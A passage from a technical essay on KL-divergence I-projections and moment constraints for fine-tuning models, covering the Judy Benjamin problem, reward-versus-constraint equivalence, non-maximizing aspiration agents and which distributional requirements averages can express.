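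The same reasoning works for any base model a if the forecaster scores log(q(x)/a(x)), the improvement over using a as the forecast. The I-projection multiplies the probabilities of all women's biographies by one factor and those of all men's by another, so forecasting with it gains 0.65 nats on average under any distribution with 50% women. A forecaster who assigned 25% to each of the four outputs would gain 1.76 nats if all the biographies were about sports, but only 0.14 if none were. No forecast can guarantee more than 0.65, because Nature may choose the I-projection, and the best forecast against it is the I-projection itself.

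The guarantee is still useful to a developer, who isn't forecasting Nature's moves. Suppose the developer has some ideal distribution c in mind and can say only that half of its biographies are of women. By the Pythagorean identity, the I-projection is 0.65 nats closer to c than the base model is, whatever else is true of c. Unlike the argument from lucky batches, this holds even if the base model is bad in other respects, but the target has to be right, and the improvement may be small compared with the remaining distance to c.

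The guarantee also depends on logarithmic loss, which Grünwald and Dawid consider clearly appropriate for problems such as data compression and some kinds of gambling. Other losses lead to other entropies and divergences. Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether people should use maximum entropy, and they warn that worst-case reasoning has its own problems.

### Objections to the rule as a way of revising beliefs

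*Probability Update* (Grove and Halpern, 2013) retells the Judy Benjamin problem, which Bas van Fraassen introduced in 1981. Judy, a soldier, is lost in a region with a Blue half and a Red half. Each half contains a headquarters area and a second company area, and she gives each of the four areas a probability of 1/4. Her headquarters then radios that, if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Red headquarters area.

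Most people say that she should still give Blue a probability of 1/2 and divide the other half into 3/8 and 1/8. Minimising KL divergence gives a different answer. The message is a moment constraint: a feature worth 1/4 in the Red headquarters area, −3/4 in the Red second company area and 0 in Blue must average zero. For the odds within Red to be 3 to 1, exp(λ) must equal 3, so λ = 1.10. The weights of the two Red areas become 1.316 and 0.439, while each Blue area keeps a weight of 1. Dividing by the total, 3.755, gives these probabilities:

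| | Blue headquarters | Blue second company | Red headquarters | Red second company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive answer | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Smallest KL divergence | 0.266 | 0.266 | 0.351 | 0.117 |

The probability of being in Blue rises from 0.5 to 0.533. Changing the odds within Red adds to the divergence in proportion to the probability of being in Red, so lowering that probability reduces the total. The probability of being in Blue rises for any odds except 1 to 1. Grove and Halpern ask whether Judy should raise it before she hears such a message, if she knows that one is coming but doesn't know the odds.

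Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony had raised a more general form of this difficulty in 1971. Suppose someone gives each face of a die a probability of 1/6 and expects to learn its long-run average. The probability of a 3 or a 4 is 1/3. Maximum entropy lowers it to 0.28 if the average turns out to be 2.5 or 4.5, and any average other than 3.5 lowers it. A coherent person's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have later, so this person would have to be certain in advance that the long-run average will be 3.5.

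One reply is that the intuitive answer to Judy's problem also conflicts with ordinary conditioning when the odds are most extreme. The message then seems only to rule out one Red area. Conditioning on that gives Blue a probability of 2/3, as minimising KL divergence does, whereas the intuitive answer stays at 1/2. Van Fraassen, who credited the observation to Peter Williams, considered it decisive against the intuitive answer.

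Grove and Halpern defend the intuitive answer by modelling the message differently. They treat it as a true report of what headquarters believes, give Judy a uniform distribution over what those beliefs might be, and condition on the report. The probability of Blue then stays at exactly 1/2, whatever odds the report gives. They acknowledge that other assumptions could give other results and doubt that any mechanical rule suits every case.

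The objection about predictable changes doesn't apply to a developer, because today's model doesn't have to equal the average of the models that future targets might produce. Grove and Halpern also criticise van Fraassen for reading the radio message as an order ("Make your beliefs be such that this is true!"), but a developer's target is an order of this kind.

For the same reason, a developer may have good reason to depart from conditioning. Suppose a developer has used an I-projection to raise the share of women in a model's biographies to 50%, and now wants only sports biographies. Discarding all the others conditions the model on the new rule, and the share of women falls to 40%. Imposing both requirements together keeps it at 50%, which is the right result if the target for women still applies.

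Another objection concerns where the averages come from. Jaynes treated the average observed in a sample as if it were the expected value, and Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, found his argument for this unsatisfactory. Jaynes had considered treating such averages as exact. Cheeseman and Stutz (2005), in a paper also called *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, call this untenable and extend the method to allow for uncertainty in the constraints. A target that a developer has simply chosen, such as 50%, has no sampling error, but the objection applies if the developer copies the target from survey data, which may be wrong.

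The shift that troubled van Fraassen can still happen, and it can be much larger than Judy's. Suppose a developer starts from the four-output model, where only 5% of sports biographies are of women, and requires half to be. The I-projection meets this target, but it also cuts the share of sports biographies from 19.5% to 9.7%. Changing the balance within sports moves the distribution less when there are fewer sports biographies, so the closest distribution contains fewer of them. The developer can prevent this by also requiring their share to stay at 19.5%. Judy would likewise get the intuitive answer by requiring Blue to stay at 1/2.

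### Flaws that nobody constrained

Within each group, the I-projection keeps the base model's flaws along with its strengths. If the base model's biographies of women are full of clichés, the new model's will be too. If the base model has already lost diversity, the I-projection doesn't restore it unless a target requires it.

Taking the closest distribution can also make a flaw more common. Suppose that 3% of the base model's biographies of women dwell on the subject's looks, compared with 0.5% of its biographies of men and about 0.7% of all its biographies. The I-projection to 50% women leaves the rate within each group unchanged but raises the overall rate to 1.75%. A second target could limit this flaw, but only if someone noticed it and could write a feature that detects it.

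## When a reward can do the same work as a constraint

The exponential tilt scores outputs one at a time, as a reward does, so a reward can express a requirement such as 50% female mentions if training also penalises KL divergence from the base model. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) contains a theorem that shows why. The paper also states that such a requirement "cannot be defined" where the reward comes from a single sequence, but this is true only of training that maximises reward without the KL penalty.

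### Without a penalty, half is at best a tie

The average reward of a distribution p is Σ p(x)r(x), which is linear in the probabilities. In the tetrahedron of the four-output biography model, distributions with the same average reward form parallel flat slices. The slice with the highest average reward touches the tetrahedron at a corner, where the model always gives the same output, or along an edge or face if several outputs tie for the highest reward.

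A model that writes half its biographies about women can maximize expected reward only if some woman's biography and some man's biography tie for the highest reward. In that case, writing 10% or 90% about women is also optimal, so the reward gives an even split no advantage. The tie breaks if a learned reward model scores every woman's biography even 0.001 higher than every man's, and then the optimum is 100% women.

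### With a penalty, the right reward gives exactly half

Now suppose the developer subtracts β·D(p‖a) and sets the reward to r(x) = β·λ·φ(x), where λ is the multiplier that meets the constraint. The identity behind the proof that the I-projection is closest also holds for distributions that miss the target, with their own average of φ in place of μ. Substituting it into the training objective gives, for any distribution p,

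E_p[r(x)] − β·D(p‖a) = β·log Z(λ) − β·D(p‖p_λ).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on p, and the second is zero only when p = p_λ. The tilt is therefore the unique optimum, and with this λ it is the I-projection.

For the biographies, λ is 2.53. With β = 0.1, a reward of 0.253 for each biography of a woman and 0 for each biography of a man is optimized when exactly 50% of the biographies are about women. A reward of 1 with β = 0.396 gives the same optimum. To require 50% sports biographies as well, the developer would set rewards of 0.268 for a biography of a woman and 0.162 for a sports biography, and a biography of a woman athlete would receive both.

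A program can compute these rewards from one text, but the developer had already used information about the population, the base model's share of 7.4%, to work out λ.

The KL term stops the share of women's biographies at half. With this term, the effective reward for an output x is r(x) − β·log(p(x)/a(x)), which depends on the model's current probability p(x). At the start of training, p equals the base model's distribution a, so a woman's biography scores 0.253 and a man's scores 0, and training makes women's biographies more common. As their share grows, so does the penalty on them, while men's biographies become rarer than in the base model and get a bonus. At 50% both score 0.062, so shifting probability between them can't raise the objective further.

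Conversely, every reward in a KL-regularised objective corresponds to a constraint. Korbak and colleagues prove that for any reward r, the optimum of this objective is proportional to a(x)·exp(r(x)/β). That distribution is the I-projection for the constraint that the average reward equal its value at the optimum. A developer who trains to this optimum has therefore met a moment constraint, perhaps without knowing its level.

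Korbak and colleagues still call the form of this optimum restrictive, and note that it doesn't let the developer choose a target freely and explicitly, such as one that balances gender and topic. Mathematically, the form restricts very little, because any target p that gives positive probability to the same outputs as the base model a is the optimum for the reward β·log(p(x)/a(x)). Their point about explicitness is stronger, because nobody could tell from a reward of 0.253 that the developer wants half.

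### The same reward on another base model

A reward of 0.253 at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of generating a woman's biography by 12.5, whatever the base model's odds were. Developers often replace their base models, and the final odds change with each one.

| Women in the base model's biographies | Share with a reward of 0.253 | Reward that would give 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 0.460 |
| 7.4% | 50% | 0.253 |
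| 18% | 73% | 0.152 |
| 50% | 93% | 0 |
| 70% | 97% | −0.085 |

A constraint keeps the share fixed by letting the weight change, whereas the share can vary under a reward with a fixed weight. In the last row, the old reward even has the wrong sign.

The same thing happens if a developer trains in rounds and uses the model from each round as the base model for the next. The reward that gave 50% in the first round gives 93% in the second and 99.4% in the third, while projecting onto the 50% constraint again would leave the model unchanged.

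Base shares also vary from prompt to prompt. Suppose half of the prompts ask for a nurse's biography and half for an engineer's, and the base model writes about a woman in 80% of the nurse biographies and 5% of the engineer biographies. A single reward for biographies of women, with a multiplier of 0.78, can bring the overall share to 50%, but women then make up 90% of the nurses and 10% of the engineers. The resulting distribution is the I-projection for a constraint on the average over prompts. Getting 50% for each occupation would require a multiplier of −1.39 for nurses and 2.94 for engineers, so the reward would have to depend on the prompt.

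Dymetman makes the transfer calculation for checkers that accept or reject answers. To get 90% accepted answers, β must be 0.23 if the base model's rate is 10%, 0.45 if it is 50%, and infinite if it is already 90%. Comparing base models at a fixed β therefore mixes up the rate that training aims for with how good each model was to begin with. Dymetman recommends stating the desired rate, estimating the base model's rate from a batch of samples and calculating β from both. Errors in the estimate shift the result. If a developer who wants 50% women takes the base share to be 6% when it is really 7.4%, the calculated reward gives 56%.

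### Whether to fix the share or the reward

Economics has a close parallel. A regulator can order a firm to produce a certain quantity, or can set a price and let the firm choose the quantity that maximises its profit. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) showed that the two are formally identical under complete knowledge, so one can be better than the other only when there is uncertainty. KL-regularised training has the same mathematical form as the firm's problem, with the reward as the price, the average of the feature as the quantity, and β times the divergence as the cost of production. The developer may be uncertain about that cost because it depends on a base model they may not have measured or built yet.

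Weitzman's rule compares how steeply the benefit and the cost of one more unit change as the quantity grows. If the benefit stays about the same while the cost rises steeply, it is better to fix the price. If the benefit falls sharply, it is better to fix the quantity. One of his examples is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Too few would be a disaster and extra ones are useless, so ordering that number of flights is safer than offering a price and hoping that enough pilots accept it.

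A fixed reward works well for correct answers to arithmetic questions, since each additional correct answer is worth about as much as the last. The β that raises a weak base model from 10% to 90% correct raises one that starts at 50% to 98.8%, which is also a good result. A target of exactly 90% would make a base model that starts at 95% worse. A target of at least 90% would avoid that damage but would not train the model to improve further.

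The share of women is different if the developer really wants half, because 93% is then about as wrong as 7%. Limits on harm are also better stated as levels. Suppose the limit is one harmful answer in a million, and a penalty brings a model down to it from one in a thousand. The same penalty would leave a model that started at one in a hundred at about one in a hundred thousand, ten times the limit.

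A fixed reward protects the base model from demands that would change it a lot. Suppose one response in a million is in Latin verse. Requiring half of all responses to be would move the model 6.2 nats, compared with 0.65 for the biographies. The reward that works for the biographies, if applied to Latin verse, would raise it only to about 12 in a million and leave nearly everything else alone. A developer has good reason to use a reward if they have no particular level in mind and only want more of something when getting it changes the model little.

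Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make a similar distinction, recommending penalties with fixed weights for soft preferences and constraints for non-negotiable requirements. They also argue for constraints on grounds of accountability. A constraint states a level that the model either meets or doesn't, so other people can check and contest it, and relaxing it is a visible change. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. This seems right to me for any organisation where one team sets requirements and another trains the model, though a team could also get the benefit by keeping the reward and publishing the level it is meant to reach.

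### What changes when a network has to do the work

The equivalence holds when training can reach any distribution. The set of all distributions is convex, but the set that a particular network can produce generally isn't, so a fixed weight may miss solutions that a constraint would pick out.

In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, the goal is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The solution is x = π/6, where cos x is 0.87. If a penalty replaces the limit, the quantity to minimise becomes cos x + w·sin x. For any weight w below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is twice the limit. For any w above 1, it is at x = 0, where sin x is 0 but cos x is at its maximum. No weight gives π/6, because the sum is concave and its minimum is always at an end of the interval.

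Ramirez and colleagues also trained a classifier under the requirement that its average predicted probability for one class be at least 70%. None of 20 fixed penalty weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. A method that adjusts the weight during training reached the target for 15 of 20 settings of its step size. Its accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight, so the experiment shows only that such a weight is hard to find.

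With right-or-wrong rewards, all models that give only accepted answers earn the same reward, so the KL term determines which of them is best. Dymetman shows that as β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the base model conditioned on acceptance. Accepted answers therefore keep their relative probabilities. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, contrast this with a form of self-training that can widen the gaps between those probabilities. At β = 0 the KL term disappears, and all models that give only accepted answers are equally good again. At any positive β the optimum still gives some rejected answers, about one in 22,000 if β is 0.1 and the base model's acceptance rate is one half.

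If the network can't represent this optimum, a much narrower model can score higher when β is small. Dymetman compares two candidate models in the example with five possible answers. One keeps the three accepted answers in their base proportions but gives a rejected answer 7% of the time. The other gives a rejected answer only 2% of the time but gives a single accepted answer 88% of the time. Once β is below about 0.064, the narrow model scores higher, because its five-point advantage in acceptance outweighs its greater distance from the base model.

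Dymetman then trained a tiny model that writes three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. The checker accepts a sequence if the first and last symbols match, but the model generates the last symbol from the middle one alone. At β = 0.2, 97% of its outputs were 000, 111 or 222, which it can produce by copying the previous symbol. At β = 0.1, 97% were 000. The base model conditioned on acceptance would have given about half its probability to the six accepted sequences whose middle symbol differs from the other two.

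The objective explains only part of this collapse. A model that copies the previous symbol and keeps 000, 111 and 222 in their base proportions is always right, as is one that always writes 000, but the first is closer to the base model and so scores higher at every positive β. The final narrowing to one sequence was therefore a failure of the search. Dymetman found a similar failure in a version where the model could represent the ideal answer, and starting from a solution for a larger β reduced it substantially. Training with the divergence measured in the opposite direction may avoid the problem.

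### Agents that act over many steps

A requirement on an agent that takes many actions in a row may concern how it spends its time. The agent's occupancy measure d(s, a) is the share of steps at which it is in situation s and takes action a, sometimes with later steps given less weight. The possible occupancy measures form a convex set with flat sides, much like the tetrahedron.

In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) study goals that depend on this measure. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of an agent whose next situation depends only on its current situation and action. In ordinary reinforcement learning the agent maximises Σ r(s, a)d(s, a), which is linear in d. In a convex MDP it instead minimises a convex function f(d), such as one that measures how far the agent's behaviour is from an expert's or how unevenly the agent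 explores.

Despite its title, the paper includes a lemma that no fixed reward is enough in general. For example, suppose a guard robot should divide its time equally between two corridors. Every fixed reward has at least one optimal policy (a rule for choosing actions) that always takes the same action in the same situation, so a robot following that policy always turns the same way at the junction. A reward that treats the corridors alike makes equal patrols optimal, but, as with the biographies, there is a tie, because never visiting the right-hand corridor is optimal too.

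A reward can have the same effect as a constraint if it changes during learning. Zahavy and colleagues set up a game between the agent and a second algorithm that chooses the rewards. If the robot has been going left, the second algorithm raises the reward for going right, and the robot learns to go right. If it then goes right too often, the reward for going left rises again. Each round's policy may be completely one-sided, but the average of the policies' occupancy measures approaches the optimum, with an error that shrinks like 1/√K after K rounds for suitable algorithms. The developer can turn this average into a single policy that takes each action in a given situation as often as the average does. At the junction, the robot then goes left or right with equal probability.

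Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024), in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, describe the same problems as a game with a very large population. Each member's reward depends on its own situation and action and on how the whole population behaves. A solution is an equilibrium, in which no member could earn more by changing only its own behaviour. They include reward maximisation with a KL penalty among these problems. Women's and men's biographies reached such an equilibrium when both earned 0.062. The lemma doesn't rule out the reward of 0.253, because the KL term supplies the part that changes with the model's behaviour.

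### Agents that meet targets instead of maximising

Jobst Heitzig and others have designed agents that have no reward to maximise. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent an "aspiration", a convex set of acceptable values for the expected totals of several quantities, such as items bought and money spent. If a total records only whether an event happens, the aspiration limits the event's probability. For example, a delivery robot might need at least a 95% chance of arriving and at most a 1% chance of breaking anything. Both requirements are moment constraints on its possible histories.

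The agent works out which averages it can still achieve from each situation and adjusts its target as it acts. Suppose it must buy three bags of coffee on average. A nearby shop sells up to four bags. A market sells between four and ten, but there is an even chance that it is closed. The agent can achieve any average from 0 to 4 by going to the shop and any average from 2 to 5 by going to the market, so either choice is acceptable. Three is a third of the way from 2 to 5, so an agent that goes to the market and finds it open aims a third of the way from four to ten and buys six bags. If the market is closed it buys none, so the average across the two cases is three.

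When the range for one action lies entirely above the target and the range for another lies entirely below, the agent can randomise between them in proportions that meet the target on average. Dima and colleagues prove that their algorithm meets any feasible aspiration. The proof assumes a correct model of a finite environment in which the agent never returns to an earlier situation. Most environments where anyone would want to use such an agent are far from meeting these conditions.

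The guarantee also covers only averages. The coffee buyer comes home with either six bags or none, never three. That may be fine for coffee, but a heating system that averages 20°C by alternating between 0°C and 40°C is useless. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that keep the variance low. This is possible because many policies usually meet the same aspiration.

The I-projection uses all of this remaining freedom to stay close to the base model. Dima and colleagues include divergence from a default policy among their criteria, alongside variance and a measure of how unpredictable the agent could make its surroundings, but they advise against minimising any of these outright. Their agent instead chooses partly at random among actions that score well on these criteria. They reason that a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

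Members of SatisfIA, the research project that Heitzig helped to start, worry that there may be no function of the world's state that a very capable agent could safely maximise, and they adopt a ban on such maximisation as a working hypothesis. They may still allow an agent to optimise some properties of its own policy, such as its entropy. Minimising KL divergence subject to a target seems to fall under this exception.

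The equivalence weakens the case for banning an objective because of its form alone. Training with a reward of 0.253 and β = 0.1 maximises a score, while training towards 50% women does not, but both have the same optimum on the original base model. They differ when the base model changes or someone lowers β, because the reward then pushes the share of women above half and the constraint does not. In 2024, SatisfIA described its work as exploratory, with no clear conclusions yet.

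## Which properties can be written as moment constraints

A developer may want a model to write about women half the time, to vary its jokes, or to take the same side whenever someone asks a certain political question. Each requirement applies to many outputs together. The first needs only one moment constraint, which sets a target for an average. Varying the jokes can require infinitely many moment constraints, and no list of them, however long, can express the requirement to take the same side every time.

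### The mixture test

Suppose a system tosses a possibly biased coin to choose which of two models answers each request. If both models meet a requirement but the system can violate it, no set of moment constraints can express that requirement.

This holds because averages are linear. If the coin picks model p with probability w and model q otherwise, the system's average for a feature φ is w·E_p[φ] + (1 − w)·E_q[φ], which lies between the two models' averages. So if both models' averages equal 0.5, or both are below a limit, the same is true of the system's average. This applies to each constraint separately, so if both models meet every constraint on a list, the system does too.

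If the acceptable distributions pass the test and include their own boundary, a list of limits on averages can express the requirement. In the tetrahedron of the four-output biography model, each limit cuts away everything on one side of a flat plane. For every unacceptable distribution, some cut removes it and keeps all the acceptable ones, so all the cuts together leave exactly the acceptable distributions. The list may have to be infinite, because finitely many flat cuts cannot leave a curved solid such as a ball.

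The condition about the boundary excludes requirements such as "more than half women". A model with 50.1% women is closer to the base model than one with 50.2%, and one with 50.01% is closer still, so no model is the closest. *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (2022) proves a lemma that a set that includes its boundary has an I-projection even if it fails the mixture test, though it may have more than one.

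Statisticians use a version of the test to find out which statistics can be specified by an average. Dimitriadis, Fissler and Ziegel (2022), in *Osband's Principle for Identification Functions*, study functions whose average is zero exactly when a proposed value for a statistic is correct. Such a function turns "the statistic equals this value" into a moment constraint. It can exist only if every mixture of two distributions with the same value of the statistic also has that value.

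### Requirements that need only a few averages

The probability that a cost exceeds a fixed level is a rate, like the share of women, so it needs only one 0-or-1 feature. A limit on a percentile can be written the same way, because "the 95th percentile of cost is at most 10" means that at most 5% of outputs have a cost above 10.

A histogram over named outcomes takes one feature for each outcome. Smith and colleagues worked with an image model that draws the faces of wild animals. About 36% of its pictures were of lions, and less than 7% were of foxes or wolves. The researchers wanted each of six animals to appear in one sixth of the pictures. Those targets add up to 1, so they leave no room for anything else, but after retraining, about 8% of the pictures still showed other animals.

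For a quantity on a continuous scale, a developer can set targets for the share of outputs at or below chosen cut-offs. Smith and colleagues did this for protein models, using the fractions of each protein that form helices and strands. For each pair of cut-offs, they defined a feature that was 1 if both fractions were at or below their cut-offs and 0 otherwise. The target was the share of natural proteins that meet this condition. They used up to 99 pairs, and the spacing of the cut-offs limits how precisely these targets fix the shape of the distribution.

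Conditional rates look harder because they are ratios. Suppose that among outputs of some kind A, a share c should have the property φ. Let 1_A be 1 for outputs of kind A and 0 for the rest. The requirement is E[φ·1_A] / E[1_A] = c, and multiplying both sides by E[1_A] gives

E[(φ − c)·1_A] = 0.

The requirement that half of all sports biographies be of women is an ordinary moment constraint. The feature is 0.5 for a woman athlete, −0.5 for a male athlete and 0 for anyone else, and its mean must be zero. A model can meet this constraint whether sports biographies make up 10% or 60% of its output, and any mixture of models that meet it also meets it.

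A model that never writes about sports also meets the constraint, and the I-projection moves partway towards such a model. It multiplies the odds of A by exp(−d), where d is the KL divergence between the new and the old distribution within A. In the four-output model d is 0.82, so the odds of a sports biography fall by more than half. The same formula gives the shift towards Blue territory in the problem that Grove and Halpern retell.

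Combining two requirements into one average loses information. A developer might want 5% of answers to be medical and 2% of those to contain an error. Requiring that 0.1% of all answers be medical ones with errors isn't enough, because a model with 10% medical answers and errors in 1% of them also meets that requirement. Dimitriadis and colleagues make this point about a test other researchers proposed for financial risk forecasts, which used one average to check two numbers.

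When the condition concerns the prompt, the model can't shrink the group, because users decide how often each prompt arrives. Smith and colleagues used such constraints for children's stories about people in given professions. In the language model they started from, the lawyer was a woman in only 18% of stories that began with a lawyer. They scored each story −1 for a man, 0 if the gender was unclear and 1 for a woman, and required an average of zero for every profession. A model that never revealed anyone's gender would also have met this requirement.

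### Requirements with curved boundaries

Some requirements pass the mixture test but have curved boundaries, so no finite list of averages captures them exactly. Many of them set an upper limit on a convex function of the distribution. Zahavy and colleagues use the fact that a well-behaved convex function equals, at each point, the largest value in a family of linear functions. Limiting the convex function therefore means applying the same limit to every linear function in the family, and each of these limits is a moment constraint.

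Entropy is an example, since a floor on entropy is a ceiling on negative entropy. For any distribution q, the average of −log q(x) over draws from p is at least the entropy of p, with equality only when q = p. So p has an entropy of at least 1 nat exactly when this average is at least 1 for every q.

The four-output model has an entropy of 0.76 nats. Minimising the divergence from it subject to a floor of 1 nat gives p(x) ∝ a(x)^(1/T), with T = 1.46. This is the base model at a higher temperature, applied to whole outputs rather than token by token as is usual for language models. The four probabilities become 3.2%, 11.5%, 23.8% and 61.5%, so the share of women doubles to 14.7% without any target for it. Of the infinitely many constraints, only the one whose q is the solution holds with equality. A developer who knew the solution in advance could replace the floor with that single constraint.

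Another way to require variety is to cap the average similarity score between two independent draws from a model. If the score is 1 for identical outcomes and 0 otherwise, this average is the sum of the squared probabilities, which Arabi and colleagues describe as the chance that two draws agree. They also train with a distance built from the same score.

The ceiling passes the test for some scores, including any positive-definite kernel. With such a kernel, each output has a vector, and the similarity of two outputs is the inner product of their vectors. Cosine similarity between text embeddings has this form. The average similarity is then the squared length of the model's average vector, so a ceiling keeps that vector inside a ball. If two models meet the ceiling, the average vector of any mixture of them lies on the line segment between their average vectors, so it is also inside the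 ball.

With a similarity score that seems just as natural, two models can meet a constraint that an even mixture of them violates. Suppose two biographies count as alike if their subjects share a gender, a field (sports or not), or both. One model writes half its biographies about female athletes and half about men in other fields. Another writes half about male athletes and half about women in other fields. Two draws from either model are alike 50% of the time, but two draws from an even mixture are alike 75% of the time, so with a ceiling of 60%, both models pass and the mixture fails. Scoring the fraction of the two attributes that match solves the problem, because the average is then 0.5 for both models and for the mixture.

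First-order stochastic dominance compares a whole distribution with a fixed reference. For costs, it requires that the new model's cost exceed each threshold t no more often than the reference's does. Each threshold gives one moment constraint, so a scale with five ratings needs four constraints, while a continuous scale needs infinitely many.

In *The Information Projection in Moment Inequality Models*, Tabri (2021) proved that a unique I-projection exists even with infinitely many constraints. The theorem requires at least one distribution that satisfies the constraints and has finite divergence from the base, along with a condition that limits extreme feature values. In one of Tabri's examples, the base distribution is uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose lower values are better, and the reference exceeds each t with probability (1 − t)². The I-projection is then the reference itself, and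 every constraint holds with equality.

If the developer checked only t = 0.5, the I-projection would put 75% of outputs in the lower half of the scale and 25% in the upper half, evenly spread within each. Costs above 0.9 would occur 5% of the time, although the reference allows 1%. Tabri's approximation uses a finer grid. In this example, it takes about 50 thresholds to ensure that neither the threshold nor the reference's cumulative share rises by more than 0.025 between neighbouring thresholds.

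Dominance over a reference guarantees that the average cost is no higher than the reference's, both overall and over the worst cases. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained language models with a relaxed form of dominance in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*.

### Requirements that fail the test

A quantity can pass the test as a floor and fail it as a ceiling, or the reverse.

| Quantity | "At least" | "At most" |
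|---|---|---|
| Average of a feature | passes | passes |
| Entropy | passes | fails |
| Variance | passes | fails |
| Chance that two draws agree | fails | passes |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of outputs | passes | fails |
| KL divergence from the base model | fails | passes |

Two models can each satisfy a ceiling on variance while a mixture of them violates it. A model whose answers are always exactly 100 words long has zero variance in length, as does one whose answers are always 500 words long. An even mixture of the two has a mean of 300 words and a variance of 40,000. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) shows more generally that mixing two distributions with the same variance but different means raises the variance.

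Fixing the mean removes the difficulty. Dimitriadis and colleagues show that the mean and variance can be fixed together by constraining two averages, those of the length and its square. A developer who doesn't want to fix the mean exactly can instead limit the average squared distance from a chosen length, say 300 words. The variance is never larger than this average, so the limit also applies to the variance. But it also rejects a model that always writes 100 words, even though that model's variance is zero.

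Equal rates between groups can't be written as moment constraints if the groups' sizes aren't fixed, because mixing two models that each have equal rates can produce unequal ones. Suppose women and men should have the same chance of being athletes, whatever that chance is. In one model, 80% of biographies are of women, and 20% of each gender are athletes. In another, 20% are of women, and 60% of each gender are athletes. In an even mixture of the two, 28% of the women and 52% of the men are athletes, because most of the men come from the model with the higher share of athletes.

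Specifying the common rate turns a requirement that two groups have equal rates into two conditional-rate constraints. Fixing the group sizes also works, because the rates then have constant denominators. If the groups consist of prompts, their sizes are already fixed. For the same reason, individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar people, can be written as moment constraints when the prompts describe the people.

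A requirement that groups differ can't be written as a moment constraint, even when the group sizes are fixed. Zahavy and colleagues discuss DIAYN, a method that teaches an agent several skills and rewards it when an observer can identify the skill it is using from the situations it visits. Suppose one agent always goes left for skill 1 and right for skill 2, and another does the opposite. The observer can identify the skill perfectly for either agent. But if a coin flip decides which agent acts, both skills lead left half the time, and the observer can't tell which skill is in use.

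The most important failure for safety is a ceiling on the average cost of the worst 5% of outputs, which people in finance call expected shortfall. Suppose the ceiling is 10. One model has a cost of 50 on 1% of its outputs and 0 on the rest, so its worst 5% average 0.01 × 50 / 0.05 = 10. A second model has a cost of 10 on every output, so its worst 5% also average 10. In an even mixture, 0.5% of outputs cost 50 and half cost 10. The worst 5% now consist of that 0.5% and another 4.5% with a cost of 10, and they average

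(0.005 × 50 + 0.045 × 10) / 0.05 = 14.

Both models meet the ceiling, but their mixture exceeds it. The average over the first model's worst 5% includes many harmless outputs, and in the mixture's worst 5%, outputs with a cost of 10 replace them.

A developer can get a sufficient moment constraint by fixing a threshold t in advance and requiring

t + E[max(cost − t, 0)] / 0.05 ≤ 10.

Every cost is at most t plus its excess over t, and the excesses among the worst 5% can't add up to more than the total of all excesses. So the left side is at least the average cost of the worst 5%. For a fixed t, the left side depends on one average, so it passes the mixture test.

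The choice of t determines which compliant models the constraint accepts. At t = 0, it limits the average cost to 0.5, so it accepts the first model but not the second. At t = 10, it forbids any cost above 10, so it accepts the second but not the first. Both settings reject the mixture. The constraint is exact when t is the model's 95th-percentile cost, so a developer could try many values of t, find the I-projection for each, and keep the closest.

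*Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures* (2024) states the general result that, on rich classes of distributions, no identification function exists for expected shortfall alone, but one exists for the percentile and shortfall together. The two models in the example have different 95th percentiles, 0 and 10. If they had the same 95th percentile, the mixture would have it too, and the average of the mixture's worst 5% would have stayed at 10.

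"Always take the same position" cannot be written as a set of moment constraints, because it allows a model that always answers yes and one that always answers no, but not a coin toss between them. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a similar example for agents. No reward based only on the current step can express the task "always go in the same direction", because mixing the actions of two optimal policies gives another optimal policy.

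A closest distribution can still exist here, but it may not be unique or stable. If the base model says yes 60% of the time, the nearest consistent model always says yes, at a divergence of 0.51 nats, compared with 0.92 for always saying no. At 50% the two are equally close, and at 49% the nearest model always says no. A small change in the base model can therefore reverse the answer every user gets. A developer can avoid this by choosing the answer in advance, which makes the requirement pointwise.

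### Requirements on how draws relate

Some of these failures occur because the property involves several outputs together, while the constraint applies to the distribution of a single output. Suppose one system tosses a coin once to choose between yes and no, then gives every user that answer. A second system tosses a new coin for each user. Any one user has a 50% chance of getting yes from either system, so no constraint on the distribution of a single output can distinguish them, even though only the first is consistent across users.

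The requirement can be written as a moment constraint if the developer treats a pair of answers as the output. The feature is 1 when the two answers agree and 0 otherwise, and its average must be 1. This passes the mixture test, because mixing "yes, yes" with "no, no" still gives two answers that agree. A system that doesn't always take the same side can satisfy the constraint only by sharing information between draws, such as the result of the first coin toss.

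The same issue arises when an agent makes several choices. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a task with two situations and two actions, where every policy is acceptable except the one that takes the second action in both situations. Any reward that scores the three acceptable policies equally gives the unacceptable one the same score. If the developer accepts different scores for the three, a lower reward for the second action puts all three above the unacceptable one. If an agent faces each situation once, limiting it to an average of one use of the second action per run doesn't solve the problem either. An agent that picks at random each time meets that limit but takes the second action twice in 25% of runs, so the developer has to put the constraint on the whole run.

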